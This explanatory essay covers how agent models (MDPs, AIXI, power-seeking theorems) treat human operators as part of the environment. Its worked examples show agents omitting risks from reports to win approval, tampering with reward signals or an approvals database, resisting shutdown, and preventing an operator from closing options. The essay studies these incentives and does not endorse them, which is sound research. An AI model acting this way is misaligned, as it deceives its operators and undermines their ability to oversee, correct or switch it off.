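# Humans as part of an AI agent's environment, and what this implies for how agents influence people

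## How models of an agent represent a person

An agent is a system that receives observations and chooses actions to score well on an objective. Its environment is everything else in the model that responds to its actions. For a chess program, that is the board and the opponent. Most AI systems also deal with people, who instruct them, rate their answers or switch them off, and the standard formal models include these people in the environment too. For many purposes this is harmless. It matters when the agent scores better by changing what a person believes or does, because the model treats changing a person as just another way of changing the environment.

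In a hypothetical example, a company's agent writes a weekly report on a project. Each report ends with a request for money or wider permissions, which an operator reads and approves or rejects. An operator is the person who instructs, supervises, rewards or can stop an agent. The agent's action is the report it files, and its observation is the operator's answer, together with any new project data. The history is all the actions and observations so far, in order. A policy is a rule that gives, for every history, the agent's next action or the probability of each possible one.

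The reward is the number the agent is built or trained to make large, here 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. The usual way to add up the weekly rewards is a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is a little below 1. This makes later approvals count for slightly less and keeps the total finite.

Histories grow without limit, so the standard model replaces them with states. A state summarizes everything in the past that is relevant to the future. A Markov decision process, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. Given these, computing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards is a well-understood problem.

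### Where the boundary goes

In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, the textbook rule is that anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily is part of its environment. The boundary depends on the agent's control rather than its knowledge. A robot's motors are part of the environment because the controller can send them a voltage but cannot arbitrarily set where the arm ends up. The computation of the reward is also part of the environment, even when it runs on a chip inside the robot, since an agent free to set its own reward would have no task left. By the same rule, the robot's operator is part of the environment, because the agent can write her a report but cannot fully control her answer.

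A common teaching example models people with very little detail. A robot collects empty drinks cans in an office, and it can search, wait for someone to bring it a can, or go and recharge. The model represents the people who bring cans as one number, the average number of cans the robot collects during a period of waiting. If the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the model represents the rescuer as a change from a low battery to a full one, with a reward of −3. The office workers have minds, but none of the robot's actions in the model work through those minds, so the model can safely omit them. A report is different because it affects the operator only through what she comes to believe.

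### From two players to one

Leaving out the person's mind can be justified in three steps. We start with a model in which the operator is a second player with her own actions, so the transition function is T(s′ | s, a, h), where h is what she does. We then assume she acts by a fixed policy π_H(h | s, a), the probability that she does h after reading report a in state s. "Fixed" means only that the same state and report always give the same probabilities, so she may still be erratic, biased or tired.

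In state s the agent files report a. The operator then does h with probability π_H(h | s, a), and the world moves to s′ with probability T(s′ | s, a, h). The chance of both is the product of the two. The agent does not choose h, so to predict the next state it adds up the products over everything she might do:

T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_h π_H(h | s, a) · T(s′ | s, a, h)

T′ no longer has her action as an input. Averaging the reward over h in the same way gives R′(s, a), and T′ and R′ together make an ordinary MDP with a single decision-maker. Each agent policy has the same expected sum of rewards in this one-player model as in the two-player model, so the best policy is the same in both.

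Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states the result for any number of other players. Game theorists call the solution of the reduced problem a best response to the others' policies. That version assumes everyone moves at once. It can still describe an operator who reads the report before she answers if each week is split into two steps and the filed report is part of the state in which she acts.

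Suppose the operator approves 50% of the agent's weekly reports when they are plain and 80% when they leave out a known risk. Each approval earns a reward of 1, so the expected reward is 0.5 for a plain report and 0.8 for one that omits the risk. If this week's report has no effect on next week's odds and the discount factor γ is 0.9, always reporting plainly has a value of 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, and always omitting the risk has a value of 8. The optimal policy therefore leaves out the risk every week, even though nobody gave the agent a goal of misleading anyone and the calculation doesn't include the operator's beliefs.

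One might reply that a real operator would catch on. The reduction can accommodate that. Garrido-Merchán extends the result to other players with a finite memory: put the memory into the state and the problem is an MDP again. Suppose, then, that the operator starts out trusting, that she discovers each omission with probability q after she has answered, and that from the first discovery onwards she approves only 20% of whatever the agent sends. A wary operator is worth 0.2 / (1 − 0.9) = 2 to the agent. Writing V for the value of always omitting while she trusts it,

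V = 0.8 + 0.9 × [(1 − q) × V + q × 2]

and V equals 5, the value of plain reporting, when q is exactly one in nine. If she discovers more omissions than that, the agent does best to report plainly. If she discovers fewer, it does best to omit and accept the eventual loss of her trust. Her suspicion enters the model as a price. If the agent cannot observe whether she has turned wary, the problem becomes a partially observable MDP, in which it has to infer her state of mind from her answers.

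Treating a person as part of the environment fails when the way she chooses changes for reasons that the state does not record. If agent and operator both learn as they go, and the model leaves out what the operator has learned, the transition function changes while the agent is still estimating it, and the usual guarantees that the agent will learn the best policy no longer hold. Garrido-Merchán complains that researchers often treat other agents as part of the environment as if this were correct by definition, when it is exact for opponents whose policies are fixed and wrong when everyone is changing during training. The approach also fails when an operator has studied the agent's code or record and responds to its whole policy, not just to the report in front of her.

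Researchers who build assistants still treat the person as part of the environment, with some success. *AvE* (2020), a method for assisting people whose goals the agent does not know, includes the effects of the human's actions in the transition function because the agent does not know the human's policy. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested the idea in a cooking game based on *Overcooked*, where two players share a kitchen and both score when either delivers a soup. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people for each kitchen layout and trained a model to imitate the human moves. They then treated the model's choices as part of the environment's dynamics and trained an agent with ordinary single-agent methods.

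Agents trained only with copies of themselves did very well with those copies but far worse with a held-out model that imitated a human player. The agent trained with a human model did much better with that held-out partner. The same pattern held with real people in most layouts, though less strongly. Training with a crude, fixed model of a person was therefore useful, but the model could not safely replace the person. A planning algorithm that relied on an inaccurate human model could do much worse than one with an accurate model, because the players got stuck.

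*Adaptive Human-AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement* (2026) loosens the assumption a little by drawing a partner at random from a population at the start of each episode and holding that partner's policy fixed until the end. The agent cannot see which partner it has, so the dynamics it faces are an average over the population, and it has to infer the partner from several moves.

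### What drops out

The reduction preserves the person's behaviour exactly, including the probability of every answer to every report, but loses the reasons for it. For example, two operators might both approve 50% of plain reports and 80% of reports that omit the risk. The first would have refused many of the requests in the shorter reports if she had known of the risk. The second already knows about the risk and dislikes padding. Both operators have the same π_H, so they give the same T′ and the same optimal policy. Under that policy, the agent gets approvals from the first operator that she would take back if she could, while with the second it has learned to write shorter reports.

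Suppose that, instead of omitting something, the second kind of report includes a cost comparison the operator asked for, and that it also wins approval 80% of the time. The optimal policy now informs her. Only the action's label has changed, while the numbers and everything the agent computes from them are the same. T′ doesn't distinguish informing someone from steering her, because it records only the report's effect and not how the report produced it.

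The model also leaves out the operator's interests. R′ is the agent's reward, so if the hidden risk comes true and ruins her project, that loss counts only if the designer has included it. In the simplest version of the example, deducting more than 0.3 per omission would make plain reports optimal. But someone first has to decide that leaving out a risk should be penalized and leaving out padding should not, and no amount of approval data can supply that decision. None of this mattered in the cooking game, because the person also wanted the soups delivered. Some models give the person a goal and choices of her own. One is the assistance game, which *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes as a game in which a human and an assistant work towards a shared reward whose parameters the assistant cannot observe.

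### Influence, persuasion and manipulation

Influence, the broadest of the three terms, is any effect of an agent's actions on a person's beliefs, preferences or behaviour. Persuasion is influence directed at changing a belief or a behaviour. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, uses the term this way and divides persuasion by how it works. Rational persuasion offers relevant facts and sound reasons, and succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. The study classes deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as a special case of manipulation. It treats coercion, which forcibly restricts a person's options, and nudging, which rearranges how the options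 are presented, as related to manipulation but distinct from it.

Other recent definitions are similar but differ in emphasis. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) contrasts reasons that a person can consciously evaluate with influence that hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) treats the exploitation of cognitive biases and heuristics as the defining feature and does not mention secrecy.

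Like the transition function, an experiment that measures only how much people change does not show how they were influenced. Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. A language model with a covert goal argued one side of a question about public policy, finance or health, and they recorded changes in participants' beliefs and willingness to commit money. They call the result "persuasive efficacy" rather than "manipulative efficacy" because a participant may have been persuaded by honest arguments, manipulative ones or both. To measure manipulation itself, they counted manipulative cues in the model's messages, but the frequency of those cues did not consistently predict how often people changed their minds.

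*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift of opinion, in a human or in another model, as successful "persuasion and manipulation". By this measure, the success rates are 82.6% for GPT-5.2 and 98.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like the operator's 80%, these figures measure only whether opinions changed, so an excellent teacher might score as highly.

A definition of manipulation needs something besides the size of the effect, but there is no agreement on what. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of evidence on general-purpose AI, describes manipulation as influencing someone towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding. It describes rational persuasion as using honest arguments that lead people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. The report adds that, in practice, researchers disagree about how to identify harmful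 manipulation and separate it from legitimate influence.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation by incentives, intent, covertness and harm, which makes much of the disagreement easier to follow.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward in training. The agent in the reporting example has an incentive to influence the operator, because its reward depends on the approval, which depends on what the operator believes about the project. An influence incentive, meaning that changing the person best serves the agent's objective, is the only axis that can be computed from the reduced model. However, Carroll and colleagues point out that a system may never act on an incentive because it lacks the data or capacity, and that a system may manipulate without such an incentive in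 its objective, as when a language model imitates manipulative passages in its training text.

Intent separates a deliberate pattern from an accident. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about the system's moral status and does not excuse its designers. One test they review, which needs no access to the system's inner workings, is whether the system would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. For example, if the operator began to approve only 40% of reports that omit the risk, and the agent had the chance to learn this and went back to including the risk, it had been omitting the risk to get approval. If it kept omitting the risk, it may only have picked up the habit from the reports it learned to write from. There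 is no consensus on such tests, or on how much intent would be enough.

Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. On their account, someone who knows about the influence and meaningfully assents to it has been persuaded, and someone who knows and does not assent has been coerced. Covertness is the axis most relevant to the omitted risk, because a report that leaves out a risk can still be true in every sentence. They give the example of a person who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you, accurately, about recent crashes. Covertness is hard to measure because people misjudge what a system is doing to them, and asking whether it changed their behaviour can prompt them to answer yes. It is also unsettled what a person must be unaware of for the influence to count as covert.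 The operator knows that a machine writes the reports and that it is trying to get the request approved, but she may not know that it has learned which facts make approval less likely.

The definitions differ most in how they treat harm. Akbulut and colleagues consider every act of manipulation harmful in its process, because it subverts the person's deliberation, whether or not a bad outcome follows. They describe Article 5 of the EU's AI Act as prohibiting subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause or are likely to cause significant harm. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) leaves harm out of its definition. It defines manipulation as the covert pursuit of an objective that the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect, and treats whether the manipulation is wrong as a separate, later question. A deliberate, covert omission that steered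 the operator to the decision she would have reached anyway is manipulation under both papers' definitions, but the Act does not prohibit it.

Judging outcomes also requires a baseline. Carroll and colleagues discuss a proposal that an action harms a person if she would have been better off on balance without it, so applying the proposal requires specifying what would have happened otherwise. Her earlier self cannot serve as the baseline, since people change anyway, often for the better. Some researchers have tried to avoid these value judgements by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the counterexample of a tutoring system that chooses the order of a student's mathematics exercises. The system has an incentive to change what the student believes and would be useless if it did not act on that incentive, and the student may have asked for this influence.

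## AIXI: people as part of an unknown program

In the reporting example, somebody had already worked out how the operator responds to each kind of report. AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter developed between 2000 and 2005, starts without that knowledge. It treats everything outside itself, including people, as a single computer program that it cannot read, and tries to get as much reward as possible from it.

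No computer can run AIXI, because its definition involves every possible program. It describes what an agent would do with unlimited computation, and researchers still use it as a reference point. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), which Hutter co-wrote, places "Universal AI", the theory built around AIXI, at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

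### How AIXI chooses an action

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) describes the agent and its environment as two programs that take turns. In each cycle, the agent's program p outputs an action, and the environment's program q returns a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward. Each program receives only the other's output. If the agent knew q, it could calculate the total reward for every policy and pick the policy with the largest total.

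AIXI does not know q, so it considers every program that could be q and gives each one a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. Every extra bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more before any evidence arrives. After each cycle, AIXI discards all the programs that would have answered its past actions with anything other than the perceptions it actually received. The rest keep their weights. AIXI then finds the policy p with the largest value of

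Σ_q 2^(−ℓ(q)) · V(p, q)

and takes that policy's first action. The sum runs over the remaining programs, and V(p, q) is the total reward that p would collect from q between now and the last cycle the agent plans for. When the next perception arrives, AIXI repeats the calculation.

Suppose only three programs could describe the operator who reads the weekly reports. A 10-bit program approves exactly those reports that name the risk. A 12-bit program approves exactly those that omit it. A 14-bit program rejects everything in the first week and afterwards approves exactly those that name the risk. AIXI weights them in the ratio 16:4:1, so it begins by naming the risk. The operator rejects the report. That eliminates the 10-bit program, leaving the 12-bit program with a probability of 80% and the 14-bit program with 20%. Next week, omitting the risk has an expected reward of 0.8 and naming it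 has 0.2, so AIXI omits it. Planning further ahead does not change this choice, because either report would reveal which of the two remaining programs is right.

Hutter shows that AIXI's predictions converge to the true probabilities if the environment follows some computable rule, possibly a random one. But good predictions do not guarantee good results. He gives the example of two worlds where the agent's first action fixes its reward at 1 or 0 forever, and the action that leads to 1 in one world leads to 0 in the other. Any agent that doesn't know which world it is in can lose all future reward with its first action. An operator who permanently shuts down an agent after one bad report would pose the same problem.

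### Where the people are

No term in this definition represents a person. Hutter mentions people when he explains why only the agent receives rewards. He says that eventually "we (humans) will be the environment", and that we want to tell the agent what is good and bad rather than the reverse. He adds that the environment may also learn from the agent, but the model does not require it to.

The designer of an ordinary MDP could mark some states as "the operator has been misled" and subtract reward for them. This isn't possible in AIXI because, as *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) points out, its model of the environment has no states to attach values to. The candidate programs may represent the operator in completely different ways, or not as a separate thing at all, and the reward is the only part of their output that matters for its own sake.

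In one of Hutter's examples, an agent has to produce paintings that a certain person likes. Nobody can write down her taste without scanning her brain, so the agent must show her paintings and record her judgements. Hutter treats her only as an unknown function that assigns a number to each painting. This assumes that her judgement of a painting doesn't depend on what she has already seen, but AIXI does not need that assumption. It could also consider programs in which looking at a hundred similar paintings teaches her to like them, and if those programs predicted her judgements better, it would plan accordingly.

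AIXI can represent people whose behaviour changes better than the one-player model with a fixed human policy can, because it uses the complete history as its state and does not assume that the environment keeps behaving in the same way. It can model an operator who learns or grows suspicious as a longer program. It cannot model a person whose behaviour no computable rule describes, and it also fails to model agents that reason as powerfully as it does. The second problem comes up again with the operator who studies the agent.

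### Weak players and human teachers

Game theory usually assumes that every player has a goal and pursues it rationally. Hutter stresses that AIXI's environment is "not a second 'player'" trying to maximize a utility of its own. The environment can contain such a player, but AIXI has to discover that from the player's moves.

Hutter discusses chess-like games, where the environment supplies the opponent's moves and, at the end, the result. If the opponent plays perfectly, the agent's best strategy is minimax, which picks the move whose worst outcome is least bad. A less capable opponent makes mistakes, and an agent that detects a pattern in them can do better by departing from minimax. He counts this as an advantage over classical game theory, which does not account for limited rationality.

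The calculation is the same when the person is a supervisor. If she tends to skim long reports on Friday afternoons, that is a regularity in the environment, like a chess player's weakness in endgames, and AIXI will use it if doing so raises expected total reward. Unlike the chess player, the supervisor hasn't agreed to a contest in which exploiting mistakes is fair, but AIXI's formula has no term for that difference.

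Near the end of the paper, Hutter warns that an agent with enough intelligence might raise its rewards by threatening or "psychologically manipulating" the people who teach it. He then qualifies the warning in two ways.

Hutter's first qualification is that this is a general sociological problem, not specific to AIXI, because any intelligence superior to ours is capable of manipulating us. Any such intelligence would have the ability, but whether it has a reason to use it depends on its objective. AIXI's objective counts a reward obtained by manipulation the same as any other. Other reward maximizers' objectives do too, so Hutter is right that AIXI is not a special case. But the problem comes from maximizing a reward that people give out, and a superior intelligence with a different objective might not have this problem.

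Hutter's second qualification is about an agent with no humans to manipulate, such as one whose rewards serve its survival. Such an agent could tamper with its own reward signal (wireheading). He thinks AIXI would probably not do this, because tampering is unlikely to help it survive in the long run, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences.

### Would AIXI tamper with its own reward?

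Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value* (2011) gives a reason for doubt. Dewey argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximize expected reward, and that this goal does not match human goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard, summarizes the consequence: such agents will alter their environments so that they score well without doing what their designers intended. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes AIXI's programmers as having a button that they press when it does something they like. The agent might earn presses by doing good work, by making bad work look good, or by taking control of the button, and the reward is the same each time. (Power over the source of reward is a subject for the next section.)

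In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau use a thought experiment called the delusion box to examine tampering. The box sits between the world and the agent's senses, and at first it passes everything through unchanged. In every cycle, the agent can act on the world and also give the box a program that rewrites the next perception before it arrives. Ring and Orseau ask which of four agents, all built like AIXI but with different objectives, would use the box.

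The reinforcement-learning agent, AIXI's type, programs the box to deliver the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle. It may be unsure whether the box exists, so Ring and Orseau calculate how confident it has to be to use it. If p is the probability of a box and r is the average reward the agent would earn without using one, then using it is worth at least p, and not using it is worth at most p·r + (1 − p). Using the box is therefore better once p exceeds 1/(2 − r). An agent that already gets approval 80% of the time would switch by the time it was about 83% sure. It only needs to overwrite the reward, and can go on observing the rest of the world accurately.

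A goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each cycle of delay halves that value. It uses the box to display the shortest series of observations that would count as success. If faking success takes three cycles and actually reaching the goal takes ten, the agent will try the box whenever it thinks the probability that the box exists is more than 2^(3−10), or 1 in 128. A prediction-seeking agent, which scores a point whenever it correctly predicts its next perception, uses the box to feed itself a predictable sequence. Both agents replace their real observations, so they can no longer see the world.

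Only the knowledge-seeking agent avoids constant use of the box. It tries to eliminate as many candidate programs as possible, and it cannot learn which world lies behind the box from output it wrote itself. Ring and Orseau conclude that this type may be the most suitable for a general AI. But they judge an agent by whether it behaves as designed, and this agent's design gives people no special standing. If frightening or deceiving someone would eliminate more programs than leaving her alone, the agent has a reason to do it.

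None of the agents so far can die, but Hutter's argument relied on that possibility. Ring and Orseau therefore add a second stage in which the environment can read and rewrite the agent's code. They compare the reinforcement-learning agent with a "survival agent", whose only objective is to keep its original code. Under certain conditions, both agents have the same best policy. Once the box provides a reward of 1 in every cycle, the reinforcement-learning agent can lose reward only if something alters its code, so it puts all its remaining effort into preventing that.

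Both Hutter's expectation and this result imply that AIXI would value its survival, but they differ on whether tampering threatens it. The comparison with drugs is undermined because a drug damages the user's judgement, whereas Ring and Orseau's agent can still reason and watch for danger. But their argument depends on the generous assumptions that the box obeys perfectly and that the rest of the world cannot get at the program inside it. The equivalence with the survival agent holds for an agent that already knows its environment and can only stay as it is or become a "simpleton" that repeats one action. Ring and Orseau present most of their results as arguments rather than formal proofs.

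Outside the thought experiment, people might notice that an agent had stopped doing its work and switch it off. Tampering would then be bad for the agent's survival, as Hutter supposed, unless the agent could keep people from noticing or acting. Ring and Orseau mention hiding, eliminating threats and "negotiating with the environment" as ways a goal-seeking agent might find a safe place to use the box. People are part of that environment, so an agent that tampers with its reward may still have reasons to influence them.

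Hutter's later work is closer to the critics' view. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which he wrote with Tom Everitt, starts from the premise that reinforcement-learning agents have an incentive to shortcut the reward sensor.

### Replacing the reward with a judgement about the world

One response is to replace the signal that the agent maximizes with a utility function, a rule that scores the state of the world. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* explains that such an agent would not enter the delusion box, because changing its perceptions doesn't change the world it is scoring. The drawback is that somebody has to specify the function.

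Dewey proposes a value learner, an agent that learns the utility function. It has a pool of possible utility functions u and assigns each a probability that depends on the history h so far. It then scores a history by the weighted sum Σ_u P(u | h) · u(h). The designer chooses P in advance, which determines what counts as evidence about the right values. According to the forum post *Value learners and wireheading*, the agent has no reason to wirehead in the usual sense because the updating is part of its definition, not a physical process it can interfere with.

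People are easier to interfere with. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a drug that changes what people want. An agent of this kind could be motivated to administer it because their new wishes would make its job easier. Whether it has this motive depends on whether, under P, a drugged person's wishes count as evidence of what is valuable. Hibbard (2015) makes the related criticism in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* that the weighted sum is itself a single, unchanging utility function, so the pool of utility functions adds nothing until someone specifies how evidence affects their probabilities.

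The formal part of replacing rewards is more developed. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) shows how to define optimal policies for AIXI-like agents with a general class of utility functions that includes earlier proposals by Hibbard and Orseau. Researchers still need to find a utility function that an agent cannot satisfy by changing people.

### Hibbard's repair

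Hibbard's own attempt includes in the definition a list of everyone alive when the agent begins to act. In the first of the design's two stages, a system observes people and learns a model of them and their world, but takes no actions except reporting the model. Separate helper programs talk to people on its behalf, each with only one person, so that none learns how to influence a whole society.

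In the second stage, an agent uses the model to choose its actions. For each possible future, it asks the modelled version of every person to rate that future from 0 to 1, then averages the ratings. It acts to bring about futures with high averages. Nobody has to write down a complete set of human values, and the shared scale gives everyone the same maximum influence on the average.

Hibbard found a flaw in this. The person who rates a future is the person as she would be in that future, after the agent has acted. Since humans are part of the agent's environment, the agent may be able to raise the score by altering them. He recognized the same flaw in his 2001 proposal to reward AI for signs of happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. He illustrates the flaw with a robot that first earns its reward by helping a man, then operates on the man's brain so that the reward continues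 whether or not it helps him.

The repair changes who does the rating:

- original score: the average rating of a future by people as they would be in that future
- repaired score: the average rating of the same future by people as they are now

Suppose an agent can either do useful work, which its operator would rate at 0.7 both now and later, or alter her so that she would rate anything at 1. Under the original score, the agent does better by altering her. Under the repaired score, a model of the present operator explores a simulation of the altered future and rates what she sees. If she rates it at 0.1, the agent does the work. Hibbard also counts only the ratings of people who exist now, so the agent cannot gain by creating new humans who are easier to please. If one of these people would be dead in the simulated future, her rating counts as 0, because leaving her out could give the agent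 a reason to kill people who give low ratings.

This removes the reward for making people easier to satisfy, but Hibbard acknowledges that the universe does not contain the resources to compute his equations exactly, so any real system would have to approximate them. The present person also sees only a short stretch of each future, in a simulation, which Hibbard admits is less accurate than living through it. He expects most people would still recognize a catastrophe. But a less visible harm, such as a population that has gradually stopped questioning what the agent tells it, might receive a good rating. The design also requires a detailed model of every person, which Hibbard calls "very intrusive". He suggests that people might consent to being modelled in return for having their values represented.

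Holding the evaluator fixed also treats learning and corruption alike. Suppose the operator supports her project because she does not know it is dangerous. If the agent told her, she would later be glad the project had been cancelled. But her present self may rate that future poorly, unless the simulation happens to show her the danger. The repaired score ignores all later changes of mind, so it discounts her later approval just as it discounts the approval of someone whose brain the agent has altered.

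The problem grows over longer periods. Hibbard writes that we would consider it a catastrophe if AI systems ran our world to serve values we had left behind, and he asks whether anyone would want today's world run according to the prejudices of past centuries. He proposes relearning people's values periodically, perhaps in every cycle, and making this a fixed part of the agent's definition rather than an action it can choose or refuse. He accepts that this is risky but considers outdated values the greater risk.

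Relearning people's values brings back some of the influence that the repair was meant to exclude. The agent can't raise its current score by making people easier to please later, but any change its actions cause in their values, deliberately or not, affects the next score. If the agent can foresee the update, it may also have a reason to stop people from changing their minds at all, since a later version of itself with different values would do less to bring about the futures it rates highly now.

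## Control of resources that people also control

The agents discussed so far had a reason to influence people because people supplied their reward or determined how a future scored. People also matter to an agent whose reward has nothing to do with them. Suppose an agent scores a point for every chemical compound it identifies correctly. It needs laboratory time, computing power and electricity, and an operator decides how much of each it gets. In the agent's model, she is a resource when she can grant something it could use, and an obstacle when she can refuse it or switch the agent off. Either way, the agent's actions can change how likely she is to make a particular decision.

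More laboratory time would also help with many other goals, and a shutdown would hinder most of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized this in his instrumental convergence thesis. He argued that some means help with so many final goals that a wide range of intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Sceptics, including the computer scientist Yann LeCun, have suggested that such worries come from attributing human drives to machines.

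### Power as average attainable value

To make the dispute more precise, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They take an MDP without its reward function and ask how well an agent in state s could do, on average, if its reward function R came from some probability distribution:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[V*_R(s) − R(s)]

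V*_R(s) is the discounted sum of rewards that the best policy for R collects from s onwards, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent cannot control. The factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

Suppose one action leads to a single permanent outcome, A, and another leads to a point where the agent can still choose between three permanent outcomes, B, C and D. Each outcome has a value per step, drawn independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The first action then has an expected value of 1/2. After the second, the agent takes the best of three draws. The chance that all three fall below x is x³, so the expected maximum is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4. These expected values are also the POWER values of the two positions. Each of the four outcomes is equally likely to have the highest value, so the second action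 is better in 3/4 of draws. In the other quarter, the agent does best to give up its options and go straight to A.

The 3/4 does not depend on the uniform distribution. Any four different values can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 orders, and in 18 of them the largest value falls on B, C or D. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this counting argument. Roughly, if the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour the first action as favour the second.

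Shutdown is their main application. Models usually represent it as a terminal state, one the agent can never leave. If an agent maximizes its average reward over the long run, most rearrangements of the rewards make it optimal to end up in some other state, because there are more of those. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for example, a player who survives can reach thousands of final situations, while one who dies immediately can reach only one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), which Turner wrote with Prasad Tadepalli, raises the guaranteed share of such rearrangements from half to three-quarters in a small example. It suggests that perhaps one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

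These results require a patient agent. With γ at 0, only the next state's reward counts, so the options beyond it are worth nothing.

### An operator who can close two outcomes

Now suppose an operator can close two of B, C and D after the agent takes the second action but before it chooses an outcome. If she does so for reasons unrelated to the agent's reward, the remaining outcome is in effect a single random draw. The expected value of the second action falls from 3/4 to 1/2, and it is better than going to A in only half of draws.

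The agent would therefore gain 1/4 on average by preventing her from closing anything. It gains for the two-thirds of reward functions where she would have left open something other than the best of the three, and preventing her makes no difference for the rest. If preventing her reduces the agent's reward by c, it is worthwhile for a share 2/3 − c + c³/3 of reward functions, which is still about 57% when c is 0.1.

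The average gain depends on how her choice relates to the agent's reward:

| Outcome the operator leaves open | Agent's expected value | Average gain from controlling her decision |
|---|---|---|
| The one the agent values most | 3/4 | 0 |
| One chosen for unrelated reasons | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| The one the agent values least | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Suppose instead that two outcomes are unavailable unless she permits them. She is then a resource, and by the same arithmetic her permission is worth as much as her restraint was before.

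As in the reporting example, the numbers don't reflect how the agent affects her decision. The agent could explain honestly why it needs all three outcomes, leave its plans out of the weekly report, or revoke her access to the controls. Only the effort each action takes and its chance of success would count.

The operator example goes further than the theorems, which cover the agent's options but not what other people lose. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents maximizing average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them when physically able to. They only conjecture that patient optimal agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of everyone else in the environment, and acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. An agent can keep its options open without disempowering an operator by earning her permission, since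 she remains as able to refuse as before.

### An AI that learns faster than the person

In *Instrumental convergence* and two companion posts, Harris and Suo (2022) describe simulations of how much one party's power disadvantages the other. The human first learns the best policy for her reward function while the AI moves at random, as if it were part of nature. Harris and Suo then freeze her policy, and the AI learns its best policy against it. They chose this setup because they think a powerful AI would probably learn so much faster than people that people would hardly change while it learned.

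This is the reduction from two players to one, with a fixed human policy. It gives the AI a large advantage, because it can adapt fully to the human's behaviour while she has never taken its existence into account. Harris and Suo repeat the process for many pairs of reward functions and average the value each player gets from each starting position. The AI's average measures the best it could do, while the human's measures how well her old habits work once an AI pursues its own goals.

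The world is a three-by-three grid. The players move at the same time and can share a cell, so neither can block the other. They affect each other only because each player's reward depends on both positions.

When both players have the same reward function, they have equal power in every situation. The human has slightly more power when she is in a corner and the AI is in the centre (0.921) than when they swap places (0.914). The AI has more moves available in the centre and uses them for their shared goal.

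When the reward functions are independent, the human has the least power where the AI has the most options. Across the 81 combinations of positions, the correlation between the two players' power is about −0.5. The AI's power hardly depends on where the human is, because the AI can exploit her fixed policy almost perfectly. Harris and Suo then gradually make the rewards more alike by mixing shared and independent rewards. The players' power remains negatively correlated until the correlation between their rewards reaches about 0.2, although this threshold depends on how the rewards are mixed.

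Harris and Suo conclude that agents whose final goals do not conflict still tend to compete over useful positions, at least in the settings they examined. They call this direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence. But much of the person's disadvantage is built into the model. A person who noticed the AI could change her route or bargain with it, and Harris accepts that the model fits an extreme case better than a period in which people and AI learn at similar speeds. The model's rewards also mean that neither player can be indifferent to where the other stands, whereas a chemist and a translation program with unrelated goals might never get in each other's way.

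### Control over the source of reward

The chemistry agent's score comes from a computer that people maintain, so the agent could control the score by controlling those people. Work on AIXI and the delusion box already raised the possibility of such tampering. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue that ordinary learning would lead an advanced agent to tamper.

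Their argument begins with the ambiguity of reward. An agent that receives a large reward learns that something about the world is satisfactory, but not what. It may conclude that the satisfactory thing was the sending of the reward, and no observation can refute this. In the reporting example, "the operator's approval produces reward" and "an entry in the approvals database produces reward" fit every past week equally well. The agent could test which is right by adding an entry itself in a week when the operator rejects the report. If the software reads the database, the reward will still arrive.

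Cohen restates the paper's six assumptions in a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about how its unknown environment works at least as well as a person does.
2. It is likely to understand the costs and benefits of learning, and to act rationally on them.
3. It is unlikely to have a large bias, before seeing any evidence, against the hypothesis that its goal concerns the physical reward signal.
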